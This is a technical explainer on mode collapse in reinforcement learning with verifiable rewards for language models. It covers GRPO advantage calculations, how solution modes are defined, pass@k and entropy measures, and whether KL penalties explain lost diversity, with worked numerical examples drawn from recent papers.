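# Mode collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and how to measure it with success rate and solution quality

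## What does mode collapse mean for a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which a generative model comes to produce only one or a few of many acceptable outputs. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of generative model, which sometimes reproduced only part of the variety in their training data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the counterpart in reinforcement learning, where several courses of action earn equal or nearly equal reward but the trained system takes only a small subset of them.

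Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made mode collapse a prominent problem for language models. In RLVR, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This makes models correct more often, but it can also make a model give the same answer every time to a question that has six right answers. The success rate doesn't detect this, because six copies of one right answer score as well as six different ones.

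### The policy and one step of its training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the probability of that answer. A model and a prompt therefore define a distribution over answers, even if only one answer is ever drawn. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from this view of a model. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. The base model is the policy before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

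RLVR needs prompts and a verifier. The verifier is software that, for example, compares a final number with an answer key or runs submitted code against tests. It typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training, the model (the policy) generates complete answers, called rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for making the adjustment, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each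 correct rollout then gets an "advantage" of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the other five, but GRPO limits how strongly one step can push any token.

This calculation does not depend on what the correct rollouts contain, so three of them earn +1.29 each whether they repeat one answer or give three different ones.

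### What counts as the same solution

A mode is a class of answers that count as the same solution under a stated rule. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) opens with a graph-colouring puzzle that has six valid answers. The number of modes among those six depends on which answers the rule treats as the same.

The number of modes depends on the rule for when two answers count as the same. For example, a puzzle might have four points A, B, C and D in a ring, each coloured red, green or blue, with A red and neighbours different. The valid colourings of B, C and D, in that order, are green-red-green, green-blue-green, green-red-blue, and the same three with green and blue swapped. There are six modes if answers with the same final colouring count as one, and three if colourings that differ only by swapping green and blue also count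 as one. If answers must have the same wording to count as one, the number has no obvious limit, because a model can describe each colouring in many ways. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the final colouring as their main rule and check their results with a renaming rule similar to the green-blue swap.

For other tasks, modes must be defined by how a solution reaches the answer. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. Every correct solution equals 18, so grouping solutions by their final answer would give only one mode. D'Aliberti and colleagues count 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 as two modes, but they count 6 + 3 + 9 as the same mode as 3 + 6 + 9 because it only reorders the numbers.

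For computer programs, the rule can be "same result when executed". One of their prompts asks for a Python function that returns a divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, other than 1 and the number itself. Two functions with different code count as one mode if they return the same four divisors, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible modes. If a divisor and its partner also count as the same (2 and 9 for 18, 2 and 41 for 82), there are only two. Any reported number of modes, or loss of modes, therefore depends on which outputs are counted as the same.

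Solutions to ordinary mathematics problems are harder to sort, because an answer key covers only the final number and doesn't distinguish between correct derivations. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, group correct derivations by their core strategy and check the grouping against human judgement. This method works on solutions that no simple program can sort, but it relies on judgement, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues have an exact test.

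Yu and colleagues also define collapse formally. They consider only valid solutions and how the policy divides its probability among their modes. Collapse has occurred when training concentrates that probability on a substantially smaller effective set of modes and suppresses modes that had a non-negligible share at the start. The definition needs the word "effective" because a language model practically never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero. If one colouring makes up 90% of the correct answers and the other five make up 2% each, all six still have nonzero probability, but the effective number of modes by Yu and colleagues' formula (the exponential of the entropy, a measure of spread) is about 1.6.

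Two harmless changes look similar to mode collapse. Probability can move from wrong answers to right ones, which is learning, or the model can settle on one way of phrasing each solution while keeping all the solutions.

### Two failures under one name

The six colourings are equally good. A model that only ever gives green-red-green has lost five alternatives, but it is right every time and no better answer exists. D'Aliberti and colleagues study this failure, which they define as a fall, during RLVR, in the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes.

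*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a different effect, a loss of solution quality. Its tasks are optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman problem, where any tour that visits every city and returns home is valid, but shorter tours are better. With 20 cities there are around 10^18 tours. A policy may find a valid but mediocre tour early on, receive reward for it, repeat it, and stop sampling the alternatives, which include shorter tours. To detect this, Li and colleagues pair the success rate (the share of problem instances for which the model gives a valid solution) with a quality ratio that compares the model's solutions with those of a conventional solver.

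Either failure can occur without the other. A policy that always returns the shortest tour has lost its variety, but its answer is optimal. One that returns a thousand different long tours has plenty of variety but poor quality. The second sense also implies that the policy could have found better answers and that training stopped it from doing so. A count of distinct answers can establish the first failure but is not enough to establish the second.

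### Pass@k and token entropy

Researchers often infer a loss of variety from two cheaper measurements, and neither of them counts modes.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a prompt is correct with probability P, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k. At P = 3/8, eight attempts include a correct one 97.7% of the time. On a single prompt, pass@k does not measure variety, because a policy that spreads its 3/8 over six correct colourings has the same pass@8 as a policy that puts it all on one. It is more useful across many prompts. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems half the time, and another always solves 50 of them and never the other 50. Both score 50% at k = 1, but at k = 8 the first scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore means that the model now rarely solves some problems even with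 k attempts, which is a different loss from giving fewer distinct solutions to a problem it still solves.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option is certain, and it equals the logarithm of the number of options when all are equally likely. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in an answer. Training software usually logs it.

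Entropy falls both when a model learns and when it collapses, so a falling value is hard to interpret. In the ring puzzle, a model that colours B, C and D at random chooses among 27 colourings, and the entropy over whole answers is ln 27 ≈ 3.30. If it learns to give only the six valid colourings, equally often, the entropy drops to ln 6 ≈ 1.79. If it then collapses to a single colouring, the entropy drops to 0. Averaged over the three tokens in each answer, the entropy goes from 1.10 to 0.60 to 0.

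Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that this confusion arises in practice. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with six variants of RLVR. In all 12 trained models they report, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so a model that only fails less often will tend to show lower average entropy. With one variant, entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet the models still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems at the two sizes. They ran each variant only once per size, which is too little to rank the variants but enough to show that a model can have near-zero entropy and decent accuracy.

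### Neighbouring problems and an earlier finding

Three other failures have similar names or symptoms. In length collapse, answers get shorter, but they can still differ from one another. Plain GRPO drove answers towards zero length in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), and one choice of training data shortened them in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). "Advantage collapse", as He and colleagues use the term, means that all rollouts in a group have equal rewards, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model also degrades when developers repeatedly train it on its own output and the rarer kinds of text disappear, which can happen without any reward.

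Before RLVR was developed, researchers had already found that fine-tuning could reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model fitted to people's preferences between answers. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared the results with those of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were substantially less varied. The tasks were summarisation and following instructions, which have no verifier, so part of the lost variety may have been bad answers.

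Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. When they compared only correct outputs, 83% of the lost variety was still missing on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% on short programming problems. They studied Olmo 3, an open model family with published intermediate versions, and found that reinforcement learning did not cause all of the loss. In the version that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's variety, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% of it in place. They measured variety by the similarity in meaning between final answers, which is coarser than counting modes and ignores the reasoning that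 led to those answers.

### Why lost alternatives matter

Losing alternative solutions to mode collapse often doesn't matter. Someone who wants one valid colouring is well served by a model that always gives the same one, and d'Aliberti and colleagues concede that counting modes doesn't measure the value of the extra solutions. The loss matters for uses that draw on the rest of the distribution.

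Repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer, works only if the answers differ. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, each of a set of graph-colouring problems 512 times. On their easiest level, where puzzles have about six valid colourings on average, the 512 answers contained 2.5 distinct ones. They tested the model as released, so the result shows that its answers are concentrated but not which part of training caused this. Search procedures that generate and rank candidates also depend on varied answers, as does majority voting, because agreement among many answers is weaker evidence if they all follow one line of reasoning.

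Users may want or need more than one answer. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. Appendicitis and a kidney stone are both plausible, and a blood count and a urine test are both reasonable next steps. If a model returns the same diagnosis every time the doctor asks, the doctor doesn't see the other one. Circumstances can also change after the model answers. For example, a meal plan fails if the shop has run out of an ingredient, and a model that produces only one plan can't offer another.

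Further training also depends on variety. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt, so it gets no signal from a prompt that the policy always answers the same way. The share of groups of eight with identical rewards rises from about 2% at a success probability of 3/8 to about 92% at 99%. He et al. found no usable signal in 28 to 45% of training batches on mathematics problems. The problem can start before reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that in models given too much supervised fine-tuning, 85% of groups provided no gradient at the worst point, and the policy almost stopped changing.

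## Why does training settle on one of several correct answers?

RLVR maximises P, the policy's total probability of giving a correct answer. P is the same however the policy divides that probability among the correct answers, so the reward doesn't favour settling on one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum. The narrowing must therefore come from how training raises P.

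### How a lead grows

Consider one prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and give each answer its own adjustable score θ_i (a logit). The policy picks answer i with probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all answers. Language models use this formula, the softmax, to turn scores into next-token probabilities, but here it covers whole answers. Training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on P. A small rise in θ_i adds to p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and takes p_i p_j from every other answer j. If answer i is correct, the other correct answers together lose p_i(P − p_i), so the net effect on P is

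p_i(1 − p_i) − p_i(P − p_i) = p_i(1 − P).

For a wrong answer the effect is −p_i P, and its logit falls.

The factor (1 − P) is the advantage of a correct answer, its reward of 1 minus the average reward P, and all correct answers share it. They don't share the factor p_i. It appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so an answer that it gives three times as often collects three times as many upward pushes. The log-ratio of two correct answers, ln(p_i/p_j), equals θ_i − θ_j and therefore changes at the rate

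(p_i − p_j)(1 − P).

This is positive whenever answer i is ahead, so any lead grows.

Training keeps the difference exp(−θ_i) − exp(−θ_j) between any two correct answers constant, because exp(−θ_i) falls at the same rate, (1 − P)/Z, for every correct answer. This constant difference determines the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and one wrong answer with probability 0.6. If each answer's weight, exp(θ), starts equal to its probability, the reciprocals of the correct answers' weights are 3.33 and 10, which differ by 6.67. When the likelier correct answer's weight reaches 10, its reciprocal is 0.1, so the other reciprocal must be 6.77 and the second answer's weight 0.148. The changes in the three logits always sum to zero, which keeps the product of the weights at 0.018, so the wrong answer's weight is then 0.012.

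| Leader's weight | Second answer's weight | Wrong answer's weight | P | Second answer's probability | Leader's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.312 | 66% | 12% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.138 | 89% | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 97% | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

On average, training raises the second answer's weight the whole time, towards a ceiling of 0.15. At first its probability rises too, because the wrong answer loses so much probability. The second answer's probability later falls because the leading answer's weight has no ceiling. When P reaches 89%, most of the gain in correctness has already happened, and the second answer still has the 10% probability it began with. It loses nearly all of that as P rises the last eleven points.

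### What the theorems establish

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this law that holds for any rewards. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where a is each outcome's reward minus the current average. d'Aliberti and colleagues apply the law to modes and state that, under 0/1 rewards, if one correct mode starts strictly ahead of the others, both P and that mode's share of the correct answers tend to 1.

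In this model, two other training algorithms also lead to the same result. Dr.GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead. Their average updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. With groups of 16 and a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, MaxRL's average step is, by the formulas, about 15 times as long as Dr.GRPO's. Both would pass through every row of the table above, at different speeds. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes only the average step length in this model.

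*Expected Return* describes the ratio between the leading outcome and the rest as growing exponentially, which overstates the effect for 0/1 rewards. Exponential growth would require the advantage to last, but when all correct answers earn the same reward, the advantage is 1 − P, which shrinks as the policy improves. In the example, the ratio of the leading answer to the second eventually grows only with the square root of training time, and the leader's rise from a 98.5% share to 99.85% takes roughly a hundred times as long as everything before it. Lochab and colleagues' formula, in which drift accelerates as the gap widens, also holds only while the advantage stays constant. Complete collapse is the limit of this process, and how close a real run gets depends on when it stops and how quickly the policy stops giving wrong answers.

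*Expected Return* also presents its law as independent of entropy bonuses (extra reward for spread-out policies) and KL penalties. This is true for the part of the update that comes from expected reward, but the bonuses and penalties also change the update directly, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail to prevent collapse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* isolates one source of an answer's initial lead in a grid experiment. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. With an entropy bonus, GRPO's samples reached both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of them went to the first. A language model can likewise write some solutions in many more ways than others, and some may have appeared far more often in its training text, so correct answers would rarely start out equally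 likely.

The calculation above is idealised. d'Aliberti and colleagues list what it omits: clipping, finite step sizes, the optimiser, entropy and KL terms, and the parameters that different answers share. The last omission is probably the largest. A language model has no separate logit for each answer. It builds an answer from hundreds of token choices, so an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probability of every other solution with similar tokens, on this prompt and on others. A rare solution that resembles the most likely one may therefore become more likely too. The calculation gives the direction in which training pushes the model, but not how strongly a given model will respond.

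Lochab and colleagues checked the algebra on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and recorded every probability during GRPO training. Probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. This confirms the mechanism for a policy with independent logits, which the proofs also assume.

### Ties and missing answers

Two correct answers with exactly equal probability stay equal in the calculation above, because p_i − p_j is zero. Real training samples only a handful of rollouts, so one answer often appears more than the other. If a group contains four correct rollouts and two answers are equally likely, they split two and two only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, the answer sampled more often is reinforced more, starts the next round with a higher probability, and tends to increase its lead from there. When Lochab and colleagues started their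 toy policy from a uniform distribution, GRPO still collapsed it onto an arbitrary answer. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical study of softmax policies, notes that even with exact gradients, the starting points from which training ends with probability shared among several options have zero measure, so a randomly chosen start would almost never be one of them.

Small groups also often miss rare answers. An answer with probability 0.02 is absent from 85% of groups of 8 (0.98^8) and from 72% of groups of 16. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold for losing an answer at a probability of about one over the group size, and argue that an answer well below it gets effectively no signal and cannot recover. d'Aliberti and colleagues bound the average size of the update to a mode's logit by a multiple of p(1 − p), where p is the mode's probability, so the bound approaches zero as the mode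 becomes rare.

A rare correct answer can become common again, but usually not within a single training run. An answer with probability 0.001 appears in 0.8% of groups of 8, and if it appears alongside wrong answers, it gets the same advantage as any other correct one. But a run that visits each prompt 20 times has only a 15% chance of sampling it even once. By the time it appears, most groups may also be all correct, and these give GRPO no training signal.

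Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often an update does harm of this kind. A group changes the policy only if it mixes correct and wrong answers. Let τ be the probability of a rare correct answer and N the group size. The chance that a group is mixed and yet lacks the rare answer is

(1 − τ)^N − (P − τ)^N − (1 − P)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare answer is absent, and the other two remove the groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. The chance that a group changes the policy without containing the rare answer is highest at intermediate group sizes. Very small groups are often all correct or all wrong, so they don't change the policy, and very large groups usually contain the rare answer.

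Plyusov and colleagues also show that an update that raises P can lower the probability of correct answers missing from the sampled group. This tends to happen on prompts that the policy already solves often. On those prompts, the sampled correct answers hold most of the probability, and since probabilities must sum to one, their gain comes partly from the unsampled correct answers.

Researchers simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 possible outputs. Of these, 10,000 were correct, and one correct output started about seven times as likely as each of the others. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size (the number of rollouts in a group). The researchers also measured what share of the initial correct probability belonged to outputs whose probability had not fallen since the start. That share stayed high with small groups and very large ones (131,072 rollouts),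 but collapsed at sizes in between. They warn against using the limits of this middle range to predict which group sizes would cause the same problem in language models.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes. The table lists the results for each size, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, next to the formula's value for an answer with probability 0.02 on a prompt with P = 0.5. The last column gives the rise in negative log-likelihood on a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model already rarely wrote. A larger rise means the trained model is less likely to write those solutions than the base model was.

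| Group size | Mixed group lacks the rare answer (calculated) | pass@1 | pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

The columns rise and fall together, and the worst group size, 8, is also a common choice in practice. This agreement is limited evidence, because it depends partly on the choice of 0.02. A rarer answer would put the calculated peak at larger groups. The evidence also comes from a single sweep on one model, and with groups of two the policy may keep its old solutions mainly because it gets fewer effective updates.

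Moderately larger groups don't prevent collapse in a policy that collapses with smaller ones. d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 in Dr.GRPO training on their five task types. The chance that two correct answers belonged to different modes rose from 0.004 to 0.008, and the share of updates with both right and wrong answers rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%.

### Training on problems the model already solves

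Judging by the table of weights, much of the narrowing seems to come late, after most of the gain in correctness. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds an explanation on a similar observation. It defines overtraining as updates that can no longer improve the metric of interest but still concentrate the policy.

Whether an update counts as overtraining depends on the metric, which here is mainly pass@256. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for large k quickly approaches zero as p grows. One success in eight rollouts suggests that p is about 1/8, where pass@256 is already within about 1.4 × 10^−15 of 1. By this standard, a problem is finished once one of eight rollouts has succeeded, and most updates in ordinary RLVR go to finished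 problems, even in the first pass through the data.

But one success is weak evidence about p. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in 4% of groups of 8 attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues account for this by assuming that all values of p are equally likely at the start, then averaging over the values that fit the observed count. By that calculation, problems with no success in eight attempts still account for 97% of the remaining value, summed over the nine possible counts from 0 to 8.

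The main run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems kept climbing, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on a held-out set stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose 0.4 points between passes 5 and 20, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

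To find out which updates lowered pass@256, separate models were each trained only on problems with a fixed number of successes (zero, one, four or eight) out of eight attempts. The model trained on problems with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on both test sets. Training only on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines. This experiment is better evidence than the time course because it changes the suspected cause directly.

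The experiment doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of eight failures or eight successes. Learning from such groups requires a fixed reward of +1 or −1, without subtracting the group's mean. Eight failures then make the sampled wrong answers less likely, and eight successes make whichever correct answers were sampled more likely. These changes cancel on average but not within any one group, so the policy can drift towards a single answer by chance, even when its success rate can't improve.

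Overtraining can lower pass@256 only if updates on one problem harm performance on others, presumably through shared parameters. On a single problem, pass@256 depends only on P, regardless of how few correct answers the model still uses. P can only rise in the softmax calculation, so without effects between problems, pass@k would rise on every problem and for every k. A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues supports this reading. Each maze had exactly one accepted sequence of moves, so there were no alternative solutions to lose, yet pass@k still dropped early in GRPO training. At the end of training, pass@1 ranged from 65.6% to 75.8% across group sizes and pass@256 from 67.3% to 76.9%, so hundreds of further attempts hardly helped.

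Overtraining explains where the wasted updates go more convincingly than it explains how they do harm. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on one training set with models of about 7 billion parameters, and they expect other causes to contribute. The part about training time has some outside support. When d'Aliberti and colleagues extended Dr.GRPO training from 8 passes to 12, the chance that two correct answers differed in mode stayed close to zero (0.004 after 8 passes and 0.013 after 12), while pass@8 fell from 44.4% to 43.4%.

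### When some correct answers are better than others

In optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman problem, valid answers differ in quality. If every valid tour earns a reward of 1, the 0/1 analysis still applies, and training may settle on a long tour because the reward does not favour shorter ones. If shorter tours earn more, expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the best tour, or on the best few if they tie. Concentration is then the intended result, and it is a failure only if it happens before the policy has found the best tour.

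The same feedback loop can favor a common mediocre answer over a rare better one, because early in training an answer's probability matters far more than its reward. Suppose the shortest tour earns 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre tour earns 0.8 and has probability 0.5, and the remaining answers are invalid and earn 0. The average reward is 0.41. The logit of the shortest tour rises at the rate 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059, and that of the mediocre tour rises at 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195, which is 33 times as fast.

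With exact gradients, training corrects this. Once the invalid answers are gone and the mediocre tour holds 99% of the probability, the average reward is 0.802. The mediocre tour's reward is now slightly below average, so its logit falls and the shortest tour starts to gain probability. With 0/1 rewards, this correction doesn't happen, because once every remaining answer is correct, every advantage is zero and the probabilities stop changing.

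The correction can take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) follows exact gradient training with three options. When the best option started at probability 0.05 and a worse one at 0.01, with the rest on a third, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two starting values were swapped, the policy first moved towards the worse option and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. The same paper proves that from a uniform start, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 5K²/t after t updates, where K is the number of options. With the starting city fixed, there are about 10^17 tours of twenty cities, so the bound is uninformative until roughly 10^35 updates. Where several options tie for best, the proof tracks only their combined probability, so even a guarantee of optimal reward doesn't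 determine how the policy divides probability among them.

Sampling makes the problem worse because a group may not contain the rarer answer at all. In the example, with 99% on the mediocre tour and 1% on the shortest, 92% of groups of 8 contain only the mediocre tour. All eight rewards are then 0.8, so the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. The other 8% of groups give a strong signal, since a single shortest tour among seven mediocre ones gets an advantage of about +2.65. If the shortest tour had a probability of one in a million, such groups would almost never occur.

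In theory, the trap isn't always permanent. The main result of *Small steps no more* is that plain softmax updates from sampled actions converge to the best option in the long run, at any constant learning rate. Two accelerated methods, natural and normalised policy gradient, take more aggressive steps. When combined with sampling and a constant learning rate, they have a fixed positive chance of choosing the same action forever, and that action may not be the best one. Even for plain softmax updates, long-run convergence doesn't guarantee that a training run of a few thousand steps will reach the best option. A policy that hasn't reached the best tour may have been moving towards it too slowly, or may have had no samples showing that a better tour existed.

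## Is the choice of KL divergence to blame?

Several papers on RLVR blame mode collapse on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q, and swapping q and p usually changes the result. Here the two distributions are the policy π and a target p that training is supposed to match. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the policy's answers, while the forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over answers sampled from the target.

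### A target with two peaks

The reverse KL is high when the policy often gives answers that are rare under the target. The forward KL is high when the policy rarely gives answers that are common under the target. Suppose five answers lie in a row with target probabilities 0.48, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.48, and the policy's distribution can have only one peak. The policy can concentrate on one of the two likely answers or spread over all five.

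| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 96% on the first answer, 1% on each of the others | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| 20% on each answer | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The narrow policy has the lower reverse KL because it almost never gives an answer from the middle. The wide policy has the lower forward KL because the narrow one assigns only 1% probability to an answer that should have 48%. This is why textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering.

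These labels assume that the policy can't match the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted two kinds of distribution to a two-peaked target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A bell curve behaved like the policies in the table. A distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every option reproduced both peaks under either divergence, because both KLs are zero when the policy equals the target. The reverse KL produces a single-peaked policy only if the target has one peak, the policy can't represent two, or training stops short of the target.

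### The argument from a shrinking target

Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that the target itself has one peak. They start from reinforcement learning that maximises expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, and define a Boltzmann target

p*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this into the definition of the reverse KL gives

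α KL(π‖p*) = α ln Z − (expected reward + α × entropy).

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p*. A smaller α makes p* sharper. A tour with reward 1 is 1.2 times as likely as one with reward 0.8 at α = 1, 7.4 times at α = 0.1, and about 485 million times at α = 0.01. GRPO has no entropy term, which Li and colleagues treat as the limit α → 0, where only the best answer keeps any probability. They conclude that GRPO inherits the mode-seeking behaviour of the reverse KL.

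The conclusion fails when several answers tie for best, as they do under 0/1 rewards. In the ring puzzle, all six valid colourings earn 1, so the Boltzmann target gives them equal probability at every α. As α approaches zero, each one's probability approaches one sixth, so the target doesn't collapse. In the same limit, the left side of the equation becomes 1 − P, so every policy that is always correct minimises it equally well, whether or not it has collapsed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this tie a degeneracy.

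With graded rewards the target does shrink to the best tour, but this doesn't explain why a policy would get stuck on a worse one. As α → 0, α KL(π‖p*) tends to 0.2 for a policy that always gives the tour worth 0.8 and to 0 for one that always gives the best tour, so the mediocre policy is also worse under the reverse KL. When Li and colleagues say that training reinforces the first good answer it finds, they are describing the feedback loop from sampling, which operates without any KL term. Their remedy doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction either, because for numerical stability it matches the policy to a target by squared error, which is the same in both directions.

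### Adding a penalty for leaving the base model

Many training runs subtract β KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues claim that this doesn't help and that the policy still collapses to one mode among the high-reward answers. The best possible policy under this objective has a known formula,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

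and for equally rewarded answers it contradicts the claim. The factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of them, so their ratio stays what it was in the base model. Take the earlier prompt with two correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one at 0.6. At β = 1 the optimum gives them 48%, 16% and 36%. At β = 0.2 it gives 74%, 25% and 1%. The correct answers stay at three to one throughout, whereas the calculation without a penalty took the leader's share of the correct answers from 75% to 98.5%.

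As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that, among all distributions q that produce only correct answers, it has the smallest KL(q‖π_ref).

At this optimum, two correct answers are exactly as likely to differ in mode as they were in the base model. P is higher than in the base model on any prompt that has both right and wrong answers, so pass@k can't fall at any k. If either measure falls during a run with 0/1 rewards and this penalty, the policy hasn't reached the optimum, and the formula can't explain the drop.

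With graded rewards, however, small gaps in reward become large ratios in probability. The table applies the formula to the earlier tour example, in which the base model gives a mediocre tour (reward 0.8) with probability 0.5, the shortest tour (reward 1) with probability 0.01, and otherwise an invalid answer (reward 0).

| β | Factor produced by a reward gap of 0.1 | Mediocre tour | Shortest tour | Invalid answers |
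|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 68% | 2% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 48% | 52% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 0.00001% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by more than 10^43. They also give the β at which two answers become equally likely, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the base model. For the tours, this is 0.2/ln 50 ≈ 0.051. In their simulation, with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the formula gives about 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. This β differs from pair to pair, so a single value won't generally balance a large set of tours.

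*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as proof that KL penalties and entropy bonuses prevent collapse, since the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability. The optimum does have this property, but it is a weak guarantee of variety because the probabilities can be tiny. At β = 0.01, the mediocre tour would appear on average about once in ten million answers.

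### Is the optimum itself too narrow?

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper appears to contradict the result for equal rewards, mostly because they define collapse differently. They want every high-reward answer to have high probability. If the base model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, the KL-regularised optimum does too, and they count that as a target with a single mode. Yu and colleagues call it collapse only when training concentrates the probability. By that definition nothing has collapsed here, because the imbalance was there before training and the objective only fails to correct it.

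GX-Chen and colleagues also show that a forward penalty, β KL(π_ref‖π), doesn't repair it. The optimum is then

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

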